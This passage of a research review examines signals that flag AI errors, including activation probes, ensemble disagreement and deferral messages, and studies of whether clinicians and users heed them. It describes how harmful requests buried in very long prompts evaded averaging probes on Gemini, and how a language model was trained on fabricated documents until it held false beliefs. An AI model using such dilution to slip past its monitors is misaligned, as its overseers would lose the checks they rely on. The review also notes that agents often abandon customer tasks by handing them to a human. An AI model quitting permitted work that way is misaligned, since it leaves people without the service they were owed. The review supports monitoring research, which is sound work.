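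Differences in set-up may explain why Roy and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained each probe on only about 400 questions, used mostly older models without instruction training, and looked at no more than the first few tokens, whereas *OpenHalDet* averages activations over the whole answer. But probes don't always outperform output-based methods on newer models. Suresh and colleagues found that a last-layer probe beat output entropy on four models, but on Llama 3.1 8B, the newest of the five, the probe scored 0.66 and entropy scored 0.70.

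### Errors made with equal confidence

These overall scores don't show whether probes find confident errors. A probe could do well by flagging the same hesitant answers that a confidence threshold already catches. Wang tested this by asking each financial question eight more times and keeping only the cases where all eight answers matched the original. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Within this group, the AUROCs were:

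| Model | Best single output signal | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The output signals were token probabilities and the model's judgment of whether its answer was true. The combined version was trained on the same labelled errors as the probe, so access to labels alone does not explain the probe's lead. The probe's lead over the output signals was largest on calculation errors, where the model found the right figures in the filing but combined them wrongly, and on answers with the wrong sign.

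This is good evidence that activations contain information about confident errors that these output signals miss. It is less clear how much of that information concerns the particular mistake. A probe applied before the model had written anything, when only the question and the filing were available, already scored 0.70 to 0.73. Including the answer added about 0.04 for two models and almost nothing for Llama. Much of the signal may therefore reflect the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, which is still useful for choosing answers to review. Surface features of the text also help the probe, since one trained on a network with random weights scored 0.625 in a smaller pilot that included all answers.

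If people review the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that the probe ranks as most suspicious, they catch 40% of the model's confident errors and miss the other 60%. If they use the model's own true-or-false judgments to choose the same number of answers, they catch 23%.

Gorbett and colleagues ran a similar test in their study of shared errors. For each of 15 models, they took the half of the claims on which the model was most confident, then compared a probe with the model's confidence. On *TruthfulQA*, where 39% of these confident judgments were wrong, the probe raised AUROC by a median of 0.18 or 0.30, depending on how they trained it. On three datasets covering film reviews, reading passages and logical entailment, the median gains were between 0.01 and 0.12. Only 17% to 26% of the confident judgments were wrong there, which left fewer errors for a probe to find.

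For Llama 405B, the largest model, the gain was at most 0.06 on any of the five sets. Size alone doesn't explain this, because two models with about 30 billion parameters had some of the largest gains. The researchers took each model's confidence from a single yes-or-no token, with any reasoning mode turned off. For some models, that token may reflect less information than their normal output would, so the comparison could overstate a probe's advantage.

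### Falsehoods that the model has learned as facts

Probes are most likely to fail when a model represents a false statement just as it represents a true one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such cases by training Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of documents they had generated. The documents treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the false claim in related tasks and usually defended it when challenged.

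Next they trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. The probe mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most absurd facts, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The probe had learned how the model represents statements the model treats as true, so it does not help when the model is mistaken.

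In a harder test that gave the probe more information, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 facts that it already knew. They trained each probe on labelled statements about 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. These included every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before that date.

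Even the successful detections may not mean that the model had doubts. When Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes with a sparse autoencoder, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference. If a model learned a mistake from ordinary text, there might be no such difference to detect.

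*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a model trained on such documents may be playing a role or hold the belief only in some contexts. The robustness tests make simple role-play less likely for the plausible facts but can't rule it out. In either case, an ordinary truth probe gave no reliable warning.

### Agents that stop before the task is done

Agents can fail without stating anything false. In the benchmark that Naagarajan and Streif used, an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers, and a run succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Their main test covered 660 runs of Llama 3.1 8B, of which 64 succeeded. In most failures the agent gave up politely, often by handing the customer to a human. The researchers compared their activation distance with much simpler signals:

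| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| How far the text differs from successful runs | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Another language model's judgment | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Activation distance | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The activation distance was significantly better than transcript length, but the researchers don't report a significance test against the number of steps. Counting steps worked about as well as the distance on airline tasks, but the distance was much better on retail tasks. After the researchers removed the part of the distance score that transcript length could predict, its overall AUROC fell to 0.68. It was 0.62 on a different set of runs that excluded every failure with a tool error.

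Confident wrong answers were harder to detect than early stopping. On school mathematics problems with a calculator, the distance scored 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.63 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Comparing the text worked slightly better for the Mistral model.

Finding the step that caused a failure is harder still, partly because many failures have no such step. The researchers replayed each failed run and checked after every database change whether the correct actions could still achieve the goal. Cancelling the wrong ticket may make the goal unreachable, but the goal remains reachable throughout if the agent never changes the ticket and hands the customer to a human. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a step that made success impossible.

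For the other failures, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, which is usually at the end of the run. Always picking the last step was therefore right 96% of the time on retail tasks, while picking the step with the largest activation distance was right 12% of the time. On failures with a verified decisive step, always picking the last step did little better than chance.

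Most of the monitor's alarms are also false when failures are rare. With a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of flagged runs are real failures if one run in 20 fails, and only 6% are if one in 100 fails. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

### From a warning to a correction

If a direction in the activations separates right answers from wrong ones, pushing the activations along it might correct an error. Roy and colleagues tried this, a technique called steering. They took the difference v between the average activations for wrong and right answers and added a multiple of it before the model produced its first word:

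h → h + αv

The experiment tested six values of α, from −3 to 3, on each of the seven models. None of the roughly 2,400 wrong answers became right.

A probe can detect a pattern that accompanies errors without causing them. But this experiment is weak evidence that steering can't work, because the researchers changed only one layer at one position. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues corrected some errors by shifting activations, so an exact zero in seven models suggests that the single-layer intervention may have been too limited to affect the answers much.

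In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected planted errors in a model's context with an AUROC above 0.98, but it did not predict whether the error would reach the final answer. When the probe triggered one kind of repair, which replaced earlier content, the repair made right answers wrong at nearly the same rate as it corrected wrong ones.

Generating a new answer may be safer than editing the activations. When Suresh and colleagues' probe flagged an answer, the model generated another by a different method, and the system abstained only if the probe flagged that one too. This reduced abstentions by 24.5% on average compared with abstaining at the first flag, while keeping the share of accurate answers high.

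A warning before a model's first action leaves more options than a later one. In *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids*, Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026) monitored a model that plans movements in two simulated tasks. They set the alarm threshold without labelled failures, and the monitor raised false alarms in at most 1% of familiar cases. When the goals were unusually distant, the monitor flagged 72 of 250 plans in one task before the model acted, and all 72 would have failed. When those runs were given a nearer goal, 26% reached it, but this did not complete the original task.

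### New topics

A probe trained on one set of errors may work less well on others. Wang trained probes on one set of financial questions and tested them on another, also based on company reports. The probes' AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output signals, which need no training. A company that adds a new kind of question would therefore have to label new errors.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar drop for a detector of shared errors, which uses two models' activations to flag false claims that both accept. With one type of probe, it scored 0.82 on subjects it had trained on but averaged only about 0.64 to 0.66 on unseen datasets. Transfer can also be unpredictable. On a set of simple factual statements, scores for different pairs of models ranged from 0.11, which means the detector ranked nearly all the errors as safer than the correct judgments, to 0.99.

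Truth probes can transfer well between sets of simple statements, as Slocum and colleagues confirmed before using their own probes. Transfer probably depends on how similar the tasks and errors are, but testing it requires labelled examples from the new task.

### Longer inputs and probes in production

A long prompt alone can make a probe fail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short requests and tested them on several kinds of input, including requests hidden in very long prompts full of code.

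A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts because the harmless tokens diluted the attack's score. If an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 5, and the surrounding 900,000 tokens of harmless code each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. A redesigned probe computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which is 5 in this example. The same dilution could affect a probe for factual errors if one false sentence appears in a long report.

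Keeping the highest score also creates more chances for a false alarm. One version that kept the single highest token score from each of 20 components missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The version that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests did much better:

| Test | Averaging probe | Redesigned probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
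| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, developed over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

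Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, with 1.3% of long attacks missed, but made training 22 times as expensive.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model judge, so a system can run the probe on every request, accept those with low scores, flag those with high scores and send only the unclear cases in between to the judge. When the judge handled 8% of requests, this combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the judge alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

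Kramár and colleagues report that this work informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini. But the rates in the table come from test sets, and the paper does not give false-alarm rates for live traffic. If one request in 1,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary coding requests, about one in nine of the redesigned probe's flags would be correct, assuming it performed as it did in the tests.

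These probes are trained to detect harmful requests, which experts can label before any model has answered them. To train a probe to detect factual errors, a developer has to check the model's own answers, and may have to do so again for a new model because the new model's activations will be different.

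## Experiments on whether people notice the signals

A warning helps a person only if they distrust the output when it is wrong and still rely on it when it is right. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers and rarely rejected the faulty one, but they were judging whether to sell a product. Experiments with clinicians and language model users measure how signals change decisions.

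### A biased model and its heat maps

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. They used the history, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 the predictions alone.

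Some predictions came from a sound model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps came from a network trained to predict age, so the maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

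Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports these changes, in percentage points:

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 (to 75.9%) | +4.4 (to 77.4%) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (to 61.7%) | −9.1 (to 63.9%) |

The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, which was not a significant improvement. They also added 1.5 points with the unbiased model, so even this small recovery may have had little to do with clinicians noticing the bias. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have.

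This was an easy test for heat maps. The clinicians saw an image containing the irrelevant feature and a map for the affected diagnosis, so they only had to recognise that bones are not evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected the clinicians to notice. Radiologists or people trained to read these maps might do better, but a hospital can't assume that its ordinary clinicians will.

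### Decisions before and after a heat map

A within-subject experiment can show which decisions a signal changes, because the same person answers before and after seeing it. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to grade brain tumours from up to 25 MRI scans each. The surgeons graded each scan alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then a heat map, and could change their answer each time. Their average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, though the further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The AI alone was right on 88% of the scans.

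The averages hide what happened when the AI was wrong. The paper's counts of changed decisions allow a separate calculation for those scans:

| Surgeons' correct decisions | AI right (670 decisions) | AI wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| With the prediction | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| With the heat map as well | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

After seeing the AI's prediction, the surgeons corrected 36 decisions and changed eight from right to wrong. The heat map then changed 13 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. On the three scans that the AI misread, the heat map led surgeons to correct three decisions and change two from right to wrong. It therefore gave them almost no help in finding the AI's errors, although three scans are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

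The surgeons saw every heat map, but the researchers also asked whether they wanted each one. Two thirds wanted one in fewer than 30% of cases, and they were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI. If a hospital made the maps optional, surgeons would probably skip the map in many cases where they and the AI made the same error.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested a heat map and then a stated diagnosis with the AI's confidence as a percentage. 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers each looked for fractures and other abnormalities in three sets of arm and hand X-rays. The AI was right on only 12 of the study's 21 sets.

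| Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| After the heat map | 49.2% | 58.8% |
| After the diagnosis and confidence | 62.6% | 57.5% |

The gain when the AI was right was significant. The researchers don't report a significant loss when it was wrong, but that happened on only nine sets, so the study could easily have missed such a loss. On those sets, students lost 9.6 points and qualified radiographers lost 4.3. On one X-ray set with an abnormality, the AI gave the wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence, so the percentage gave no warning of the error.

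Participants' trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the study, even though nobody told them the correct diagnoses. These results are weak evidence about normal radiography because the data date from 2021, 43% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, and their accuracy without AI was close to chance.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. Explanations based on similar cases or named concepts improved both opinions and decisions in several studies. This fits the results for concept scores in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment.

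### Deliberately faulty explanations

An explanation can also be wrong when the recommendation is sound. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind each one. Eight clinicians set doses for 40 cases without AI, with the recommended dose, and with both the dose and its explanation. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 when the explanation was added. The difference made by adding the explanation was not significant. The clinicians' confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 without AI to 7.8 with the recommendation and 8.5 with the explanation as well.

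For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations so that the factors no longer matched their supposed effects, and experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations was medically plausible. The clinicians were not aware of the change. The AI's benefit, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became negative. The four junior clinicians were especially vulnerable.

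This result could mean that the clinicians believed the nonsense and adjusted their doses to fit it. It could also mean that they recognised the nonsense and lost confidence in the recommendation, which was still good because the researchers had altered only the explanation. The combined score can't distinguish these cases, and only the first would show that the clinicians missed the signal. The sample is also very small, and Ud Din and colleagues classify any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

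### A message that the model defers

When an AI abstains, people have no explanation to interpret. Researchers often estimate the benefit of abstention by simulation. They collect answers from doctors and an AI separately, then calculate their combined accuracy if the doctors took over the AI's uncertain cases. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) found that such a combination read chest X-rays better than either the AI or the physicians alone. The calculation assumes that doctors make the same decisions on cases the AI passes to them as they would have made without any AI.

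Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For one randomly chosen group, the system hid its wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". It still showed its other predictions for the same patient. The clinicians in this group first had to confirm that the message expressed no opinion about the diagnosis. For the conditions on which the AI was wrong, or its prediction was withheld, the results were:

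| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment and did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who did not need a treatment and got it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The message eliminated almost all the unnecessary treatments caused by the wrong predictions, but none of the missed treatments. The increase in missed treatments over the no-AI level was significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The researchers don't report a test of the difference between 50% and 55%.

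Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, or paid more attention to the diagnoses the AI did show. Experience with such tools may help, as missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in their practice but by only 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

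The system in this experiment used the patients' known diagnoses, which a real system would not have, to hide every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the predictions it hid were correct. A real system would miss confident errors and show them as normal predictions. The 55% is therefore probably optimistic for people first using such a tool, though clearer training might improve it. In an earlier wildlife-conservation experiment that the paper cites, the AI either showed its whole output or withheld it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Withholding only part of an output may be what misleads people.

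### Stated doubt and its absence

A language model can express doubt in the answer itself. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how people respond to such doubt, with 45 bilingual participants for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in one of those languages and 30 in English. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

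People relied less on answers that opened with a hedge. They relied on answers with emphatic openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese, and they relied even more on answers with a plain opening such as "The answer is". People therefore seem to assume they needn't check an answer that has no hedge. Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely express their confidence unless asked.

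The researchers combined these rates with the errors of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that they had prompted to state its certainty. In English, 11.3% of its emphatic answers were wrong, so the chance that a person relies on a wrong one is

0.663 × 0.113 = 0.075, or 7.5%

This calculation assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers. That was unavoidable in the experiment because participants never saw the answers, but a reader who knows something about the subject may reject an absurd answer. The error rate also comes from an old model.

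The same hedge can have a different effect in another language. GPT-4o hedged most often in Japanese, but the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A developer who tests a warning only in English may therefore overestimate how well it works in other languages.

Showing more detailed uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people check more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marked on single tokens, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the whole answer. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that they got better at finding its errors. Marking relations did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking, which is a problem if the marks miss errors the AI makes confidently. Marking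 the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

### Clarifying questions and less checking

A clarifying question can also signal that a model lacks information. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, examined how people treat the answer that follows. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock that someone must install within a week. Half got an answer immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person completed three tasks, and in two of them the answer broke a stated requirement.

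People who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time reviewing the response and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement. They were also more satisfied, although they didn't trust the assistant more in general. They were especially likely to accept an error closely related to the topic of a question. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wants to install the lock or have someone else do it, then follow that choice but miss the deadline.

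Some of the difference may be harmless, because the questions let the assistant fit its response to the person's preferences and so gave that group fewer reasons to request changes. This doesn't explain why people accepted errors near the topic of a question more often than errors elsewhere, since every response in that group respected the stated preferences. Feeling understood on one point may make people less careful about related ones.

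Participants could find these errors by comparing the response with a short list of requirements. Factual errors seem harder to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a statement that contradicted the source linked beside it. In the main study, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI.

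### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

People in these experiments encountered wrong outputs far more often than most users of a good system would:

| Experiment | Cases in which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, brain tumours | 3 of 25 |
| Rainey and colleagues, X-rays | 9 of 21 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, deferral | about 3 of 6 per clinician |
| Zheng and colleagues, everyday tasks | 2 of 3 per participant |

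This matters because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in 100 did. If the same holds for AI errors, a clinician who sees one wrong prediction in 100 will overlook a larger share of them than these experiments suggest.

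With an alarm, people check warnings instead of searching for errors themselves. When errors are rare, most of the warnings are false, and people start to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) examined the records of 112 primary-care clinicians whose software displayed reminders during patient visits. With each additional reminder in a visit, the likelihood that the clinician would accept one fell by 30%. Visits with many reminders may also have involved sicker patients and less time, so the number of reminders may not have caused the whole drop. Some of the ignored reminders were probably irrelevant, but a clinician who has learned to dismiss reminders quickly may also dismiss an important one.

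The experiments with AI signals could not measure this kind of habit. Most were online surveys of 15 to 40 minutes, too short for anyone to experience months of false alarms or learn from a patient's outcome. The participants also knew they were being studied, which may have made them more careful than usual. On the other hand, a mistake in a vignette harms nobody, and Jabbour and colleagues point out that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate with real patients. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are still good evidence that a signal changed decisions under those conditions, but the effect in routine work could be larger or smaller.

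## Follow-up studies of signals in systems in use

A system in daily use handles unselected cases, so its records can show how many errors a signal catches when errors occur at their real-world rate. Someone still has to find out which outputs were wrong. Hospitals can often do this because a specialist can reread the scan or wait for the patient's outcome, so most of the evidence is medical.

### Five outlines of one liver

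At the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, an AI system outlines the liver on CT scans so that doctors can measure the organ and plan treatment. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested six warning signals on 400 of the centre's own scans and 100 scans from nearly 70 other sites in seven countries. Three readers graded every outline. An outline counted as a failure if at least two readers thought it needed edits on 10% or more of the liver's slices. The system failed on 13 of the centre's own scans and 5 of the others.

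The system runs five networks, each trained on a different four fifths of the training scans, and combines their outlines. The best signal measures how much the five outlines differ. For each of the ten pairs of outlines, a program calculates what share of the two surfaces lies within 2 millimetres of each other, then averages the ten results. It raises a flag if the average falls below 99.67%. The signal needs little extra computation because the system already produces the five outlines.

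The table compares this signal with four others. The false alarms are approximate because they come from rounded rates.

| Signal | Failures caught, own scans (of 13) | False alarms (of 387) | Failures caught, other sites (of 5) | False alarms (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 7 | 77 | 2 | 46 |
| Energy | 4 | 58 | 0 | 38 |
| Disagreement, point by point | 10 | 143 | 5 | 44 |
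| Disagreement in volume | 11 | 89 | 5 | 23 |
| Disagreement in surface | 13 | 46 | 5 | 22 |

A reviewer who opened only the scans with a surface flag would look at about 59 of the centre's 400 scans and find all 13 failures. Fewer than one in four of the flagged scans would be failures, but checking an outline is quick compared with drawing one. Using the softmax flag instead, the reviewer would open about 84 scans and still miss six failures.

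Ensembles don't always do this well, since their members can all miss the same things, as in Johnson and colleagues' experiment. The liver failures came mostly from unusual anatomy, such as an enlarged liver, many cysts or a distended stomach. The training scans probably contained too few such cases for the networks to learn where the edge was, so each network placed it differently. Measuring the surface helps because a strip missing from the edge of a large organ changes its volume very little.

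Eighteen failures are too few to show that the signal never misses a failure. A signal that misses one failure in ten would still catch 18 out of 18 about 15% of the time. The surface measure caught significantly more failures than the softmax and energy scores, but it caught only two or three more than the other two measures of disagreement, which could be chance.

The definition of a failure also matters. Bennett and colleagues set the thresholds on another 400 scans, on which a single radiologist had found 52 failures. They chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the surface signal, this measure was 0.64 on these scans but 0.88 on the centre's test scans, although signals normally do worse on new data. The likely explanation is that the single radiologist was stricter. That radiologist failed 13% of the outlines in the first set and would have failed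 10% of those in the centre's test scans, where only 3% failed by majority vote. The failures counted in the test were therefore mainly those on which two readers agreed, which were probably the most obvious. If the false-alarm rate on the first set was also 12%, the signal detected only about three quarters of the failures that the stricter radiologist saw.

The same threshold falsely flagged 23% of good outlines at other sites, instead of 12%. A hospital that adopts the signal should therefore set its own threshold, which requires a set of known failures. At a failure rate of 3%, someone would have to check about 1,600 outlines to find 52 failures. Bennett and colleagues warn that a hospital may have to repeat this work whenever the model changes.

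### Five models check a commercial product

A hospital that buys an AI product usually can't see its probabilities or activations, or run several versions of it. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that needs only the product's yes-or-no answers. The researchers trained five networks to detect bleeding inside the skull on CT scans and compared the networks' answers with those of a commercial product cleared by the US regulator, the FDA.

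They ran it on 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a haemorrhage:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |
| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 20% |

For the 138 errors in the first row, all five other models agreed with the product and the monitor gave no warning. These errors make up 4.7% of the scans, which the paper gives as 4%, and 23% of the product's errors. The 23% measures the monitor alone, whereas the 4.7% also depends on how often the product errs. If a product were wrong in 4% of cases, a monitor that always agreed with it would also miss errors in only 4% of cases.

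The two percentages can move in opposite directions. Almost half of these scans showed a haemorrhage, far more than in most hospital departments. If only 5% did, and the product and the monitor performed as they did here on scans with and without a haemorrhage, unanimous errors would fall to about 1.7% of all scans but rise to about 30% of the product's errors. A hospital that looked only at the first percentage would think the monitor had improved.

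A radiologist reading a single scan also needs to know how likely a unanimous answer is to be wrong. The paper's counts imply that the product missed 532 haemorrhages and reported 60 that weren't there. For 117 of the missed haemorrhages, all five of the monitor's models also answered no. Of the scans on which the product and all five models agreed there was no haemorrhage, 12% had one. If 5% of scans had haemorrhages, that figure would be just under 1%. A unanimous "no" is therefore reassuring in an outpatient clinic, but much less so where haemorrhages are common.

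Most of the unanimous errors involved very faint haemorrhages or other features that look like bleeding. Training five networks does not help much if the evidence in the image is too weak for any of them. All five also learned from the same public collection of scans, and Fang and colleagues could not find out whether the product's developers had also used that collection.

### From disagreement to a flag

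At least one model disagreed with the product on the other 454 errors. If every disagreement raised a flag, radiologists would need to look more closely at 1,302 of the 2,919 scans, including 848 that the product had read correctly. Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter rules. If the product reports a haemorrhage, the monitor raises a flag only when no more than two of the five models agree. If the product reports none, the monitor raises a flag only when all five disagree.

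Under the second rule, the radiologist gets no warning if the product misses a haemorrhage that only four of the five models detect, because the fifth model also misses it. Of the 454 errors, 415 were missed haemorrhages, so fewer than 454 would trigger a warning, perhaps far fewer.

Fang and colleagues chose a strict rule because they wanted to avoid needless reviews. They compared the relative gain in accuracy, assuming that radiologists correct every flagged error, with the share of cases reviewed for nothing:

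| Share of scans with a haemorrhage | Product reports a haemorrhage: gain | Needless reviews | Product reports none: gain | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

They conclude that flagging negative results is not worthwhile when haemorrhages are rare, because needless reviews (1.4%) outnumber the missed haemorrhages found (0.41%). That comparison is too simple because it treats a needless review and a missed haemorrhage as equally bad. In the bottom row, where the product is right on 98% of its negative results, the flags find about four missed haemorrhages per 1,000 negative results and cause 14 needless reviews. Many hospitals would accept three or four needless reviews to find one missed haemorrhage.

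The 38% figure also needs careful interpretation. When only 5% of scans show a haemorrhage, fewer than half of the product's positive results are right, so correcting a modest number of the wrong ones produces a large relative gain. No radiologist acted on the flags in this study, and the figure assumes that radiologists would correct every flagged error. That is optimistic, given how clinicians responded to warnings in the experiments with Jabbour and colleagues' deferral message.

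These counts come from a May 2025 preprint of a study published that October in *npj Digital Medicine*. Stanford Medicine's summary of the published version, *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, also gives the undetected errors as 4% of cases and omits that they were almost a quarter of all errors. It gives the 38% gain for images that contain a haemorrhage, but in the preprint the gain is for images on which the product reported one.

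The monitor needs no labels once it is running, but the full version was trained on 18,370 labelled scans, and a hospital would need a new labelled collection for each further task. The policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) adds that the monitor's performance differed by patients' sex, age and race, probably because some groups were scarce in the training data. The monitor, and perhaps the product too, may give patients from such groups less protection.

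### Photographs that a system refuses to read

Eye-screening programmes have used abstention for years. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and a photograph of the back of the eye shows the damage early enough to treat it. Google developed a system that grades these photographs and declines to grade those below a set quality. Around 2019 its researchers watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics in Thailand and interviewed them. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses could not always take photographs of the required quality under clinic conditions.

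An article in MIT Technology Review, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), reports that the system refused more than a fifth of the images. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The usual procedure, sending the photographs to a specialist elsewhere, could take ten weeks, while the system could give a result in ten minutes. But a patient whose photograph it refused had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Nurses were especially frustrated when a refused photograph looked healthy to them. Some spent time retaking or editing the picture. Editing is worrying because an edited picture may pass the quality check without containing any more information about the eye.

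The refusal rate has not fallen much since. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked 4,537 photographs from 45 sites where Google's system had screened about 600,000 patients between 2019 and 2023. The system refused to grade 947 of them (20.9%). Specialists found 596 of the same photographs (13.1%) impossible to grade, so at least 351 of the photographs the system refused were ones a specialist could read. The system refused 32.5% of photographs of patients over 60 and 14.9% of the others, possibly because older people more often have cataracts and pupils that don't open fully.

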